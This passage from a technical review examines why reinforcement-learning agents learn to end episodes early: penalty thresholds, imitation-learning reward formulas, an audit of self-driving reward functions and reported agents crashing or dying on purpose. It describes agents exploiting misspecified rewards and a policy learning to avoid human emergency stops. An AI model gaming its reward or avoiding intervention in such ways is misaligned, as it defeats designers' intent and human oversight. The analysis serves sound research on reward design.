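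Massiani and colleagues suggest applying the penalty at the earliest event that makes failure inevitable, which avoids much of this shrinkage. For the drone, that would mean penalizing it for cutting its motors at a height from which it can't recover. The designer then has to know which states are beyond recovery, but the kernel is seldom known in that much detail.

### Where a finite penalty stops being a guarantee

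The theorem covers tasks in which the agent must avoid failure with certainty. Massiani and colleagues show that it doesn't extend to tasks that allow a small risk of failure. In their counterexample, an agent can stay where it is for no reward, or take an action that earns 1 point and leads to failure. The discounted risk of failure can be at most 0.01. With γ = 0.1, the best policy within that limit takes the fatal action 10% of the time.

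No penalty reliably produces this policy. If θ is the probability of the fatal action and P is the penalty, the penalized return is proportional to θ × (1 − 0.1 × P). The best choice is to fail every time when P is below 10 and never to fail when P is above 10. When P is exactly 10, every θ gives the same return, so training could settle on 10% or 100%. A designer who wants at most one crash in a thousand trips can't reliably get that by adjusting P alone.

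Randomness in the policy causes a milder problem. Many algorithms use entropy regularization, which adds a bonus for keeping the choice of actions unpredictable. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, extend the earlier analysis to such agents and find that no finite penalty makes them perfectly safe, because every action keeps some probability. That probability falls exponentially as the action's value drops. If the strength of the bonus is 1, for example, an agent chooses an action worth 10 points less than another about 22,000 times less often. A stronger bonus makes this difference smaller. A large enough penalty can make the remaining risk as small as the designer likes. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is also the one that the strictly constrained agent would favour, so a designer can train with the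 randomness and then remove it.

The proof in *Safe Value Functions* treats the value of each state as a separate number. In a neural network, the estimates for safe and doomed states depend on the same parameters, so a higher penalty can also distort the estimates for safe states. Massiani, Heim and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety when a network estimates the values.

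### A bound from the range of rewards

A designer who can't calculate V_worst can replace it with something more pessimistic. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use only the highest reward, the lowest reward, the discount factor and a horizon H, within which every unsafe action leads to a failure. In their model the agent never leaves the failure state, and pays C there at every step for ever. The best that an unsafe action can bring is the highest reward for H steps followed by endless payments of C. The worst that a safe one can bring is the lowest reward for ever. The safe action is always better if

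C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

C is a charge per step, so its discounted total, C/(1 − γ), is what should be compared with a one-off penalty. Take γ = 0.99. If every step costs 1, the formula requires C > 1, so the total must exceed 100. If steps on the doomed path cost nothing, C must exceed 1/γ^H, so the total must exceed 100/γ^H. These thresholds match the direct calculations for immediate and delayed catastrophes.

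The bound is looser on the dock. Rewards there range from −1 to 9, and with the ledge one step away the bound is about 110, almost three times the 38.8 given by the formula in *Safe Value Functions*. It is larger because it assumes that a safe robot might incur the step cost forever and that a doomed one might receive 9 points on its way over the edge. But the designer can compute it without solving the task first.

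Thomas and colleagues built this into an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and looks 10 steps ahead. After every episode, it recalculates C from the highest and lowest rewards so far. They tested it on simulated walking and running robots, after removing the survival bonus so that the reward wouldn't already favour staying upright. The algorithm earned similar or better returns than several safety-oriented algorithms that don't learn a model, with far fewer failures. When they fixed C by hand, larger values led to fewer failures but slower learning.

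But H is still a guess. The value 10 was chosen because it worked slightly better than 5, and the true horizon is unknown. If the drone's free fall takes 50 steps, a horizon of 10 gives a total penalty of about 111, but 165 is needed. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies a similar argument to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data, but caps the estimated value of unsafe actions instead of using a penalty.

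An appendix by Thomas and colleagues sketches an untested extension to random outcomes. It allows some risk p and assumes that any action riskier than p leads to a failure within H steps with probability at least q. The resulting bound on C works only if q × γ^H is greater than p. But they also note that q can't be greater than p, so this condition can't be met and the sketch doesn't produce a usable penalty. The counterexample in *Safe Value Functions* also gives a reason to doubt that any single penalty could hold an agent to a chosen level of risk.

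### Dead ends in planning

Planning researchers encountered a version of this problem earlier. A planner calculates a policy from a complete description of the task, usually the policy that reaches a goal at the lowest average cost. The standard theory assumed that the goal was reachable from every state. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, dropped that assumption and asked how a planner should handle dead ends, the states from which it can't reach the goal.

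The obvious answer is to charge a fixed penalty D on entering one, but this has an odd consequence. Take a state with a single action, which reaches the goal with a small probability ε, leads to a dead end otherwise, and costs ε × (D + 1). The average cost from that state is

ε × (D + 1) + (1 − ε) × D = D + ε,

so a state with some hope of success is worse than a dead end. Raising D doesn't help, because the cost of the state rises with it.

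Kolobov and colleagues therefore cap the cost of every state at D. Whenever the expected cost of reaching the goal is D or more, the agent gives up and incurs a penalty of D. They prove that this is equivalent to an ordinary planning problem with one extra action, available in every state, that ends the task with a penalty of D. A dock robot with D = 50 and no reward at the goal would quit whenever more than 50 steps remained.

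Termination-seeking is a deliberate feature here, and in their example it is sensible. Someone with a ticket to a concert in another city could hire a private jet to be sure of arriving, but missing the concert only wastes the ticket, so a cheap flight with a risky connection is the better choice. In that example, D is the actual loss from missing the concert. A catastrophe penalty on the dock enters the calculation in the same way, but a designer who sets it at 20 doesn't mean that saving 20 steps would make up for wrecking the robot.

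If the designer intends D as a prohibition, it must be large enough to act as one. Kolobov and colleagues prove that there is a finite threshold above which the best policies are the same as for an infinite penalty. These policies first maximize the chance of reaching the goal and then minimize the cost. In their illustration, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while another costs 1 and leads to a dead end half the time. With D = 4, both have an average cost of 3, so the planner might choose either, even though the first is twice as likely to succeed. Any larger D makes the first action better. The threshold is the saving divided by the added risk, 2/0.5 = 4, as it was for the shortcut along the dock.

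They know of no principled way to choose D, but say it is usually easy to guess by looking at the problem. A value of 500 gave the right policy on all 21 of their test problems. With good starting estimates that identified most of the dead ends, raising D to 500 million changed the solution time by at most a factor of 1.5. A planner can use such a large penalty because the penalty is in its task description, whereas a learning agent has to discover it by failing.

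An infinite penalty, which would seem to avoid the guesswork, fails when every policy carries some risk. Every policy then has an infinite expected cost, so the planner can't rank a climber's careful route up Everest above a reckless one. Kolobov and colleagues solve this by ranking policies by their probability of success and using cost only to break ties. *The Weakest Link* (2026) applies a growing penalty to the training of language models. Its safety guarantee likewise requires that at least one policy can satisfy the constraint, because otherwise every policy incurs an infinite penalty in the limit.

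## Controlled experiments: pendulums and imitation learning

The thresholds above describe the best policy, which training may not find. To show that the sign of the reward makes agents end their episodes, an experimenter has to change the sign, or the value of an ending, and keep the rest of the task the same. Researchers have done this with a simulated pendulum and, more often, in imitation learning, where a classifier supplies the rewards and their sign depends on the designer's choice of formula.

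### The inverted pendulum

Hämäläinen and colleagues simulated a pendulum that a motor has to balance upside down. If α is the angle from upright in radians and τ is the motor's torque, each step costs α² + τ². The cost is lowest when the pendulum is upright and the motor is off. The policy has one parameter, θ, which sets the torque at each step to θ × α. A negative θ pushes the pendulum back towards upright, and a positive θ pushes it further over. Because θ is the only parameter, they could plot the cost of a range of policies, averaged over ten starting angles, instead of training an agent that might not find the best one.

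Without early termination, the best value of θ is about −0.1. The plot also has a false optimum near zero, where the pendulum hangs down and the motor does almost nothing. It is better than nearby values of θ but not the best overall, so an algorithm that improves the policy through small changes can get stuck there.

They then ended the episode whenever the angle passed 2 radians, about 115 degrees. This removed the false optimum at zero, since the pendulum could no longer reach the hanging position. But a new one appeared at θ = 0.5, where the motor pushes the pendulum in the direction it is already leaning until it passes the limit, which ends the episode and stops the costs.

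The paper's equations show why an algorithm might keep toppling the pendulum even though balancing it has a lower total cost. Starting half a radian from upright, the pendulum passes the limit in 27 steps with θ = 0.5, at a total cost of about 40. Balancing for 200 steps with θ = −0.1 has a total cost of about 28. But small changes to θ = 0.5 don't lower the cost, because a weaker push prolongs the fall and a much stronger one uses more torque.

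Next they changed only the reward, replacing the costs with e^(−α²) + e^(−τ²), which is 2 for an upright pendulum with the motor off and never falls below zero. With these rewards, early termination removed false optima and created no new ones. Keeping the costs but adding a bonus for every step before termination, or a penalty for the last step, also made the landscape much smoother.

A landscape shows where an algorithm could settle, but not how often it does. Hämäläinen and colleagues then trained a simulated humanoid with and without early termination, and termination helped there too. They didn't repeat the comparison between costs and positive rewards on the humanoid.

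### How a classifier supplies the reward

Imitation learning is used for tasks that people can demonstrate but can't easily describe with a reward function. In the adversarial version, a classifier and an agent train in alternation. The classifier, usually called the discriminator, receives steps from the expert's demonstrations and from the agent, and learns to tell them apart. For each step, it outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the step came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D, so the agent learns behavior that the classifier misclassifies as the expert's.

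The designer still has to choose a formula that turns D into a reward. Three are common, and they differ in sign (the logarithms are natural ones):

| D | log D | −log(1 − D) | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (clearly not the expert) | −4.61 | 0.01 | −4.60 |
| 0.5 (can't tell) | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 (probably the expert) | −0.11 | 2.30 | 2.20 |

D is a probability, so the reward, log D, can't be positive. A perfect imitator's steps look exactly like the expert's, so the best a classifier can do is guess, which gives every step D = 0.5 and a reward of −0.693. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, a perfect imitator scores −693.

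A simulated walker that staggers for ten steps and falls scores about −46, even if the classifier gives each step D = 0.01. That is 647 points more than it would score by imitating the expert perfectly. For the fall to score less, the classifier would have to put the probability that each of the ten steps came from the expert below about 10⁻³⁰. Discounting narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With γ = 0.99, endless perfect imitation scores about −69 and the fall about −44.

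The theory behind these formulas doesn't cover this case. The proofs that such rewards bring the agent's behaviour closer to the expert's assume that all episodes have the same length, as Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*

### Positive rewards have the opposite bias

The original adversarial method used the formula −log(1 − D), which gives a positive reward at every step. Kostrikov and colleagues show how this can favor a longer route in a task with three states. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal, which ends the episode. An agent can instead go back to the first state once and repeat the first move before finishing. The backward step earns almost nothing, because the expert never takes it, but the agent earns the reward for the first move twice. With γ = 0.99 and the best possible classifier,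 the route with the detour is worth about 2.44 and the expert's route about 1.78.

A positive reward can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5, so the agent learned nothing from the expert and received 0.69 points for every step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, this agent reached about a third of the expert's score. It also beat an agent that had learned to copy the expert's actions directly.

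The formula log D − log(1 − D), used in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), gives a perfect imitator zero reward. But an untrained agent moves nothing like an expert, so the classifier easily distinguishes the two, and nearly all the agent's early rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents therefore commonly learn to finish episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

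### Learning what an ending is worth

Kostrikov and colleagues fix the problem by dropping the assumption that an ending is worth zero. They add an explicit absorbing state to both the expert's and the agent's data, and let the classifier score it like any other state. Their program marks this state by setting an extra input to one and every other input to zero.

If the expert never falls, only the agent's episodes reach the absorbing state early, and the classifier learns to give that state a low score. At a score of D = 0.1, the AIRL formula gives a reward of −2.2 per step. Summed over an infinite horizon with γ = 0.99, this is worth about −218 at the moment of the fall. In effect, the algorithm learns a catastrophe penalty from the demonstrations. If the expert ends its episodes, for example by reaching a goal, the absorbing state gets a higher score and the agent has a reason to finish.

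Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. The demonstrations came from people controlling the arm in virtual reality. With the reward −log(1 − D), the agent failed completely without the correction, even with 600 demonstrations, but soon learned to imitate them once the correction was added. They also ran the AIRL formula with and without the correction, and concluded that it too needs the correction to keep the agent from ending episodes early.

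### When a task can end in several ways

The remedy uses one absorbing state for every kind of ending. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara object that the remedy can't distinguish success from failure. Suppose an episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or steps into lava, and the expert always reaches the goal. The absorbing state is the same after either ending, so a high score for it rewards both. If the classifier gives it D = 0.6, the AIRL formula makes either ending worth about 40 points at γ = 0.99. The classifier can still give the step into the lava a low score, but a score of D = 0.01 subtracts only 4.6 points, and only once.

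To test this, Jena and colleagues used five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In the other three, an episode can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door always ends the episode. In DistShift, stepping into lava ends the episode. The table gives the share of 60 test runs in which the agent completed the task.

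| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log 0.5 at every step, no learning from the expert | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Agents with the positive reward wandered until the time limit. A constant reward of −0.69 per step solved Empty without information from the expert, because the agent could stop the penalty only by reaching the goal. In GoToDoor, the same constant sent the agent to the nearest door, which is the red one a quarter of the time. (Jena and colleagues give the success rate as 25% in their text and 38% in their table.) The learned absorbing-state reward did no better there, at 26%, as their objection predicts.

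The best results came from log D − log(1 − D), which they call a neutral reward. They argue that an agent can't gain by looping, because the penalty for each step unlike the expert's offsets the reward for repeating an expert-like one. They also argue that it can't gain by stopping early, because it would give up rewards for further imitation. Both arguments assume a perfect classifier and an agent that can already follow the expert, so they don't apply to the start of training, when Kostrikov and colleagues saw episodes end early.

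The plain log D reward did only slightly worse than the neutral one. In GoToDoor, the difference between 0.93 and 0.97 is about two runs out of 60. One likely reason is that the expert needed only about ten steps to finish. Ten perfectly imitated steps lose 6.9 points, while two clearly wrong steps into the lava lose 9.2, so a trained agent had little or nothing to gain by ending an episode badly. These short tasks are therefore a weak test of termination bias. The experiment also used only three training runs per method and its own version of Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm, with a different underlying learning rule.

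### Larger comparisons

If the neutral reward removed the bias, it should also work for agents that have to stay upright for a long time. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six standard simulated robots. The scores below run from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the expert, and some agents score slightly above 1.

| Robot | Can the episode end early? | log D | log D − log(1 − D) | −log(1 − D) |
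|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.10 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Hopper | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.07 |
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| Reacher | No | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

HalfCheetah and Reacher always run for a fixed number of steps, so their agents can't escape a negative reward. All three formulas work on both. log D fails on all four robots whose episodes can end in a fall. The neutral reward fails on three of those and does poorly on the fourth, BipedalWalker. This contradicts the general claim by Jena and colleagues but fits Kostrikov and colleagues' account of early training.

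The formula −1/D, which is always negative but has no logarithm, also failed on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, so the logarithm isn't the cause. Three positive formulas without a logarithm did about as well as −log(1 − D). But a positive sign isn't always enough, since e^D scored near zero on Ant and 0.24 on Walker2d. This formula gives at least 1 point for even the least expert-like step, and Wang suspects that rewarding bad steps so much harms early training.

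The learning algorithm also matters. When Wang trained agents on BipedalWalker, the neutral reward worked well with TD3, which reuses old experience, but poorly with PPO, which learns only from fresh experience. The log D reward failed with both.

Wang measured scores, not episode lengths, so some of these agents may have failed for reasons other than falling on purpose. Orsini and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying dozens of design choices at random. In five of the tasks, the episode ends early if the robot falls over or drops the pen it is holding. On these, −log(1 − D) often did best and log D worst. The gap disappeared when they switched on Kostrikov and colleagues' absorbing state, with log D then only marginally behind the best formula on every task with demonstrations from a trained agent.

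The absorbing state changes only what the agent receives when an episode ends, leaving the formula for ordinary steps the same, and that was enough to turn the worst reward into a good one. Together with the results from Wang's fixed-length tasks, this is strong evidence that a negative reward hurts performance because the agent receives zero after an episode ends, not because the reward is a poor guide to the expert's behaviour.

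It is less certain how far the result extends. The bodies are all simulated, and Hopper, Walker2d and Ant appear in both Wang's study and that of Orsini and colleagues. In the five tasks that can end early, ending is always a failure, so the study doesn't test whether a learned absorbing-state reward works when the same task can end well or badly.

### Newer tests

In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem while training simulated road users to imitate real traffic. In their simulator, a vehicle's episode ends when it collides or leaves the road. They report that the AIRL formula usually gives a negative average reward, which often leads agents to end their episodes as fast as possible. In earlier work, they dealt with this by adding 5 to every reward.

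A fixed bonus of 5 points gives uneven protection, because a classifier that is better at spotting simulated driving gives lower rewards, which leaves the agent with less reason to avoid a crash. Konstantinidis and colleagues therefore recalculated the bonus in every round of training to hold the average reward at a chosen target. When they applied this to their earlier model, the share of vehicles that collided fell from 1.09% to 0.67% on one set of traffic recordings and from 1.38% to 0.70% on another. These are averages over seven training runs, which varied fairly widely. The experiment compares two sizes of bonus, so it supports the link between reward level and crashes, but without a no-bonus version it doesn't show how bad the original problem was.

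Adding a constant would encourage survival without changing which behaviour is best in the classifier's terms if every episode had the same length, but they describe it as doing so without that condition. Their results show that the size of the constant matters. As they raised the target from 1 to 39, the vehicles crashed and left the road less often. The vehicles' positions matched the real traffic better at first and then worse, as staying on the road began to count for more than driving like a person.

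An ending can also act as a hidden penalty, as it did for the car in *ReBound*. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) fine-tunes a policy from a human supervisor's interventions, where pressing an emergency stop ends the episode. The authors set the reward for interventions to zero and treated each stop as a true termination. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, the reverse of termination-seeking, and its success rate at the task collapsed. The authors now treat a stop as a truncation.

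The main benchmarks in much current work on imitation learning can't reveal either effect. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a language model to search for better formulas for turning the classifier's output into a reward. For the simulated robots, they followed common practice and fixed every episode at 1,000 steps, so a robot can't avoid later penalties by falling. They let episodes vary in length for a set of simplified Atari games, because fixing the length made performance much worse. A formula that scores well in the fixed-length robot tests could still teach a robot to fall when falling ends the episode.

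## An audit of reward functions for self-driving cars

Experiments with pendulums and imitation learning show that the incentive can arise, but not how often people write it into rewards for tasks they care about. Self-driving is a good test because every designer knows from the start that the car must not crash. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 19 papers that apply reinforcement learning to driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They picked ten arbitrarily for close study. Only one of the ten fully stated its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and step length, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the other papers' authors for the missing details. The calculation that follows covers nine of the ten, because a collision appears to be impossible in the tenth.

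### The crash-or-park test

The test compares two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would rank the parked car higher, but seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher total reward. Knox and colleagues add up the rewards without discounting, which they regard as the correct way to define a task that ends, although nearly all the papers discount during training. They didn't calculate returns for the nine papers outside the close study, but they expect a similar proportion to fail the test.

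One of the seven comes from Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), who trained a car to get through a roundabout in CARLA, a driving simulator. At every tenth of a second, the car receives its speed in metres per second as a reward, up to a maximum of 5 points, and loses 0.1 points for the time. A collision costs 10 points and leaving the lane costs 1, and either one ends the episode. (There is also a small penalty for steering, which the calculation ignores.) Knox and colleagues assume a 125-metre route, a speed of 5 metres per second and a crash that takes the car out of its lane. With the task's limit of 50 seconds, the returns are:

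- crashing halfway: 125 × 5 − 125 × 0.1 − 10 − 1 = 601.5
- staying parked: 500 × (−0.1) = −50
- arriving: 250 × 5 − 250 × 0.1 = 1,225

The collision penalty is worth two steps of driving at the best speed, or a fifth of a second.

### Progress rewards and waiting costs

A crash can score higher than staying parked for two reasons. The car may have earned a lot by driving before it crashed, or it may lose points while standing still, and a crash ends that loss. Only the second can make a car seek termination, since a car that earns points by driving gives up its later rewards when it crashes. Knox and colleagues don't separate the two causes, but it's possible to do so from the reward functions in their appendices.

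| Task | Reward per step for standing still | Parked | Crash halfway | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game | 0 | 0 | 532,980 | 1,065,960 |
| City driving (CIRL) | 0 | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Original CARLA benchmark | 0 | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Highway driving | the car can't stop | 0 | about 670 | about 1,355 |
| City driving with traffic lights | +0.25 | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| Roundabout | −0.1 | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
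| Hierarchical planner | about −10.2 | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Left turn at an intersection | −0.01 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | −0.1 | −120 | about −2,342 | −31.4 |

(For LeTS-Drive, the appendix prints a crash return of −515.71, but its own formula gives about −2,342, and only that figure fits the crash rate that the authors derive from it.)

The first five tasks fail the test purely because of what the car earns before the collision. In CIRL, the car earns its speed in km/h every tenth of a second, so two steps at 60 km/h earn 120 points, more than the 100 it loses for hitting a pedestrian. In the original CARLA benchmark, the car earns 1 point per metre and loses 0.00002 points for total collision damage. The racing game has no collision penalty, and Knox and colleagues say that nobody should judge it by real-world safety standards. These reward functions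 penalize crashes far too little, but none of them gives the car a reason to end its episode early.

That leaves two tasks that penalize standing still. On the roundabout, this penalty accounts for only 37.5 points of the 651.5-point gap between crashing and parking, but it would be enough by itself to make crashing score higher. Without any reward for speed, crashing would score −23.5 and parking −50.

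In the hierarchical planner, the penalty for waiting determines whether a collision scores better than standing still. A learned policy chooses manoeuvres about once a second, and a conventional planner carries them out. Each second, the car loses one point for every metre per second of difference between its actual and desired speeds, or 16.67 points if it is standing still and the desired speed is 60 km/h. It loses 1 more point for covering no distance and gains 7.5 for being far from other vehicles, so its net loss is about 10.2 points per second. It loses 50 points for a collision, about as many as for five seconds of standing still. It also loses 50 points if it runs out of time, so waiting until the time limit doesn't avoid that penalty.

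This result assumes that the desired speed stays at 60 km/h for a car that never moves, but the policy can raise or lower that speed. If the car lowered it to below about 21 km/h and kept it there, parking would earn more reward than crashing. Below about 17 km/h, parking would earn more even than arriving, and the likely failure would be stalling. Knox and colleagues expect that other assumptions wouldn't change their qualitative results, but this one could.

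The test compares a crash with parking, but termination-seeking depends on how a crash compares with the best safe continuation. Arriving scores highest in all nine rows, so a car that can complete the route has no reason to crash on either of the two tasks with a waiting penalty. The incentive appears when the road ahead is blocked, or when the car hasn't yet learned to get through. On the roundabout, the penalty for a collision equals that for 10 seconds of waiting, so a car that expects to stay blocked for longer scores better by crashing. Driving out of the lane scores better still, because it ends the episode with a penalty equal to one second of waiting. Discounting doesn't remove the incentive. With the γ of 0.99 that Chen and his co-authors applied every 0.4 seconds, a car that waits out the full 50 seconds still loses about 29 points.

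The two tasks that pass the test also penalize waiting. They pass because their collision penalties are large compared with the penalty for the longest wait they allow. In the left-turn task, a collision loses 10 points, as much as 200 seconds of waiting, and the episode lasts 20 seconds, or 60 in a version with blocked views. In LeTS-Drive, the collision penalty rises with the square of the car's speed, but even the gentlest bump loses 500 points, as much as 500 seconds of waiting, and episodes stop after 120 seconds. If the LeTS-Drive car had to wait behind an obstacle for ten minutes, bumping gently into it would score higher. The left-turn reward is safer because training used a γ of 0.99, under which even an endless wait loses less than 10 points.

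### The indifference point

A reward function can pass the crash-or-park test and still accept an appalling accident rate. To measure this, Knox and colleagues ask how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. If p is the share of trips that succeed and every other trip ends in a crash halfway, driving and parking have the same average return when

parked = p × arrive + (1 − p) × crash.

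The value of p that solves this equation is the indifference point. For the left turn, it is (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835, or about five successful turns for every crash. Each successful trip covers the whole route and each crash covers half of it, so the distance driven per collision is

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route.

The route here is about 20 metres long, which puts the break-even point at 0.11 km (110 metres) per collision. A car that crashes less often than that scores better by driving than by staying parked.

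LeTS-Drive is the strictest of the nine, with an indifference point of 1.02 km per collision. Knox and colleagues estimated a crash rate for drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most often. They multiplied the group's rate of police-reported collisions by 37 to allow for a blood alcohol level over the legal limit. LeTS-Drive's indifference point corresponds to about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as this estimate. The seven reward functions that fail the first test have no indifference point, because driving scores higher than parking even if every trip ends in a crash.

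The human figures are rough, and the calculated ones depend on the route length and time limit, but no plausible correction would close a 2,000-fold gap. When waiting carries a penalty, a longer time limit lowers the score for parking, so driving can score better than parking even with more crashes. If the left turn had the 60-second limit, the parked car would score −3 instead of −1, and the accepted crash rate would rise from one every 110 metres to one every 47.

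### Would a realistic penalty stop the car from moving?

Suppose the left-turn task were designed so that driving scored higher than parking only for a car that crashes less often than the drunk teenager, who has one collision per roughly 2,000 km, or 100,000 successful turns. Each successful turn scores 1.8 points more than staying parked, so the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 points instead of 10. A beginner that crashes on one turn in ten would then lose about 18,000 points per turn on average, compared with 1 point for staying parked.

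Knox and colleagues raise this objection themselves. With a heavy collision penalty, a learning algorithm may correctly learn that its driving isn't good enough yet, stop moving, and never gather the experience it needs to improve. They reply that designers could start with a policy that already drives reasonably well. Alternatively, designers could set the true penalty at a level suited to the real world, begin training with a much smaller one, and raise it as the driving improves. A permanently small penalty isn't a good compromise, because the size that discourages crashes without stopping the car depends on how well the car currently drives.

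The reply is plausible, but they leave testing it in practice to later research. It also assumes that a beginner loses few points by staying parked. Like the beginner on the loading dock, one that can't get through the roundabout doesn't have that option, since it loses 50 points by standing still and about 10 by crashing. A schedule of rising crash penalties would have to start near 50 there, or the designer would have to remove the penalty for waiting during early training.

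### What the trained cars did

The audit involved no training. Knox and colleagues saw no "blatantly catastrophic loopholes" in the behavior that the papers report. They suggest that the designers would have noticed any such behavior and changed the reward until it stopped. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy.

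This explanation is only partly reassuring, because trial and error tests a reward with one algorithm, one length of training and one set of roads. A penalty for waiting that does no harm on clear roads could still make crashing the better choice behind a broken-down lorry, and a designer who never simulated that situation wouldn't find out. The crashes that did happen are also hard to explain from the published results. Of the eight closely studied papers whose rewards include hints about how to drive, such as a bonus for overtaking, only three report the return their trained cars achieved. Without the return, a reader can't tell whether a car crashed because the reward favored crashing or because the car had learned badly.

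### Later checks on reward functions

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) examined a newer, overlapping set of driving papers in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*. They sort the reward terms into categories but don't calculate returns, so their review doesn't update the count of seven out of nine. It does show that penalties for waiting remain in use, since two papers penalize every time step and two penalize a speed of zero. The only method they found for validating a driving reward was the manual checks by Knox and colleagues, which they consider impractical for complex traffic. They propose using software that generates dangerous scenarios instead.

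Abouelazm and colleagues also recast the crash-or-park result as a problem of waiting, in which a car behind an obstacle crashes because the accumulated penalty for standing still exceeds the penalty for a collision. This is termination-seeking, but it describes at most two of the seven failures.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the idea of checking a reward against human judgment. It goes from a single comparison, such as crashing versus parking, to a score for how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviors matches a person's. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests two deliberately odd, hand-written policies for a simulated humanoid, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both score about as well on the benchmark's walking and crawling rewards as the best trained policies. As in the driving audit, hand-picked behavior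 exposes a fault in the reward without any training, though neither policy relies on ending an episode early.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a simulated car 1 point for reaching its goal, subtracts 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road, and doesn't penalize time. A parked car scores 0 and a car that crashes halfway and never arrives scores −0.75, so this reward passes the crash-or-park test. Its indifference point is three arrivals for every four such crashes, which is laxer than the five to one in the left-turn example. But a crash doesn't end the episode and waiting isn't penalized, so the car gains nothing by crashing to escape a long wait.

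## Reported cases of agents dying, crashing or quitting on purpose

Knox and colleagues worked out what a reward function favored, but they trained no cars, so they couldn't show an agent acting on it. People who do train agents sometimes report a game character that jumps to its death over and over, or runs at an enemy it should avoid. In most of these reports, the agent died because of what it could collect afterwards, even though the behavior looks like termination-seeking.

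"On purpose" means only that training or search favored the death because of what followed from it. Leaving aside the steps it takes to get there, dying scores higher when

value after death − P > value of carrying on.

If death ends the episode, the value after it is zero, so the agent gains by dying only when continuing is worth less than −P. But in many video games, a death uses up one of several lives and play continues. The value after death can be high, so an agent may gain by dying even if no reward in the game is negative.

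An experimenter could tell these motives apart by changing whether death ends the episode. An agent that dies to escape step costs would have no reason to do so if the episode continued after a death, as it does in *Cliff Walking*. If every death ended the episode, an agent that dies to get later rewards would lose them.

### A Pac-Man that paid for time

The best candidate for a case of an agent dying to escape costs comes from a hobby-sized project. In an undated post, *Teaching Pac-Man the Value of Life*, Perez describes the first test of a Pac-Man agent that he and the rest of SparkDev's AI team had begun to train. The team rewarded Pac-Man for eating pellets and ghosts. It punished him for getting caught by a ghost and also for living too long, so that he would finish levels quickly. Pac-Man sat still until he saw a ghost and then headed straight for it. The program that controlled the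 ghosts couldn't handle this, and Pac-Man ended up chasing a ghost across the map.

A time penalty could produce this behavior, especially in a beginner. Suppose Pac-Man loses 1 point per step and 500 for getting caught, and the pellets on a level are worth 1,000 in total. A player that clears the level in 800 steps scores 200, and one that runs into a ghost after 10 steps scores −510, so a good player should stay alive. But a beginner that sits still for 2,000 steps scores −2,000, which is 1,490 points worse than running into the ghost after 10.

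Those numbers are invented. Perez gives no reward values, so nobody can check whether the real ones satisfy the inequality. He says only that the rewards failed to convey what the team wanted, without singling out the time penalty. The form of the penalty is also unclear. If it applied once, after a deadline, Pac-Man could have avoided it by dying at any time before then and would have had no reason to hurry.

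Two details don't fit the cost explanation well. An agent that loses points at every step should go looking for a ghost instead of waiting for one to appear, unless it can't detect ghosts at a distance. The team also rewarded Pac-Man for eating ghosts, which he can do only for a short time after eating a special pellet. An agent that had collected this reward a few times but hadn't learned when ghosts are dangerous might run at every ghost it saw.

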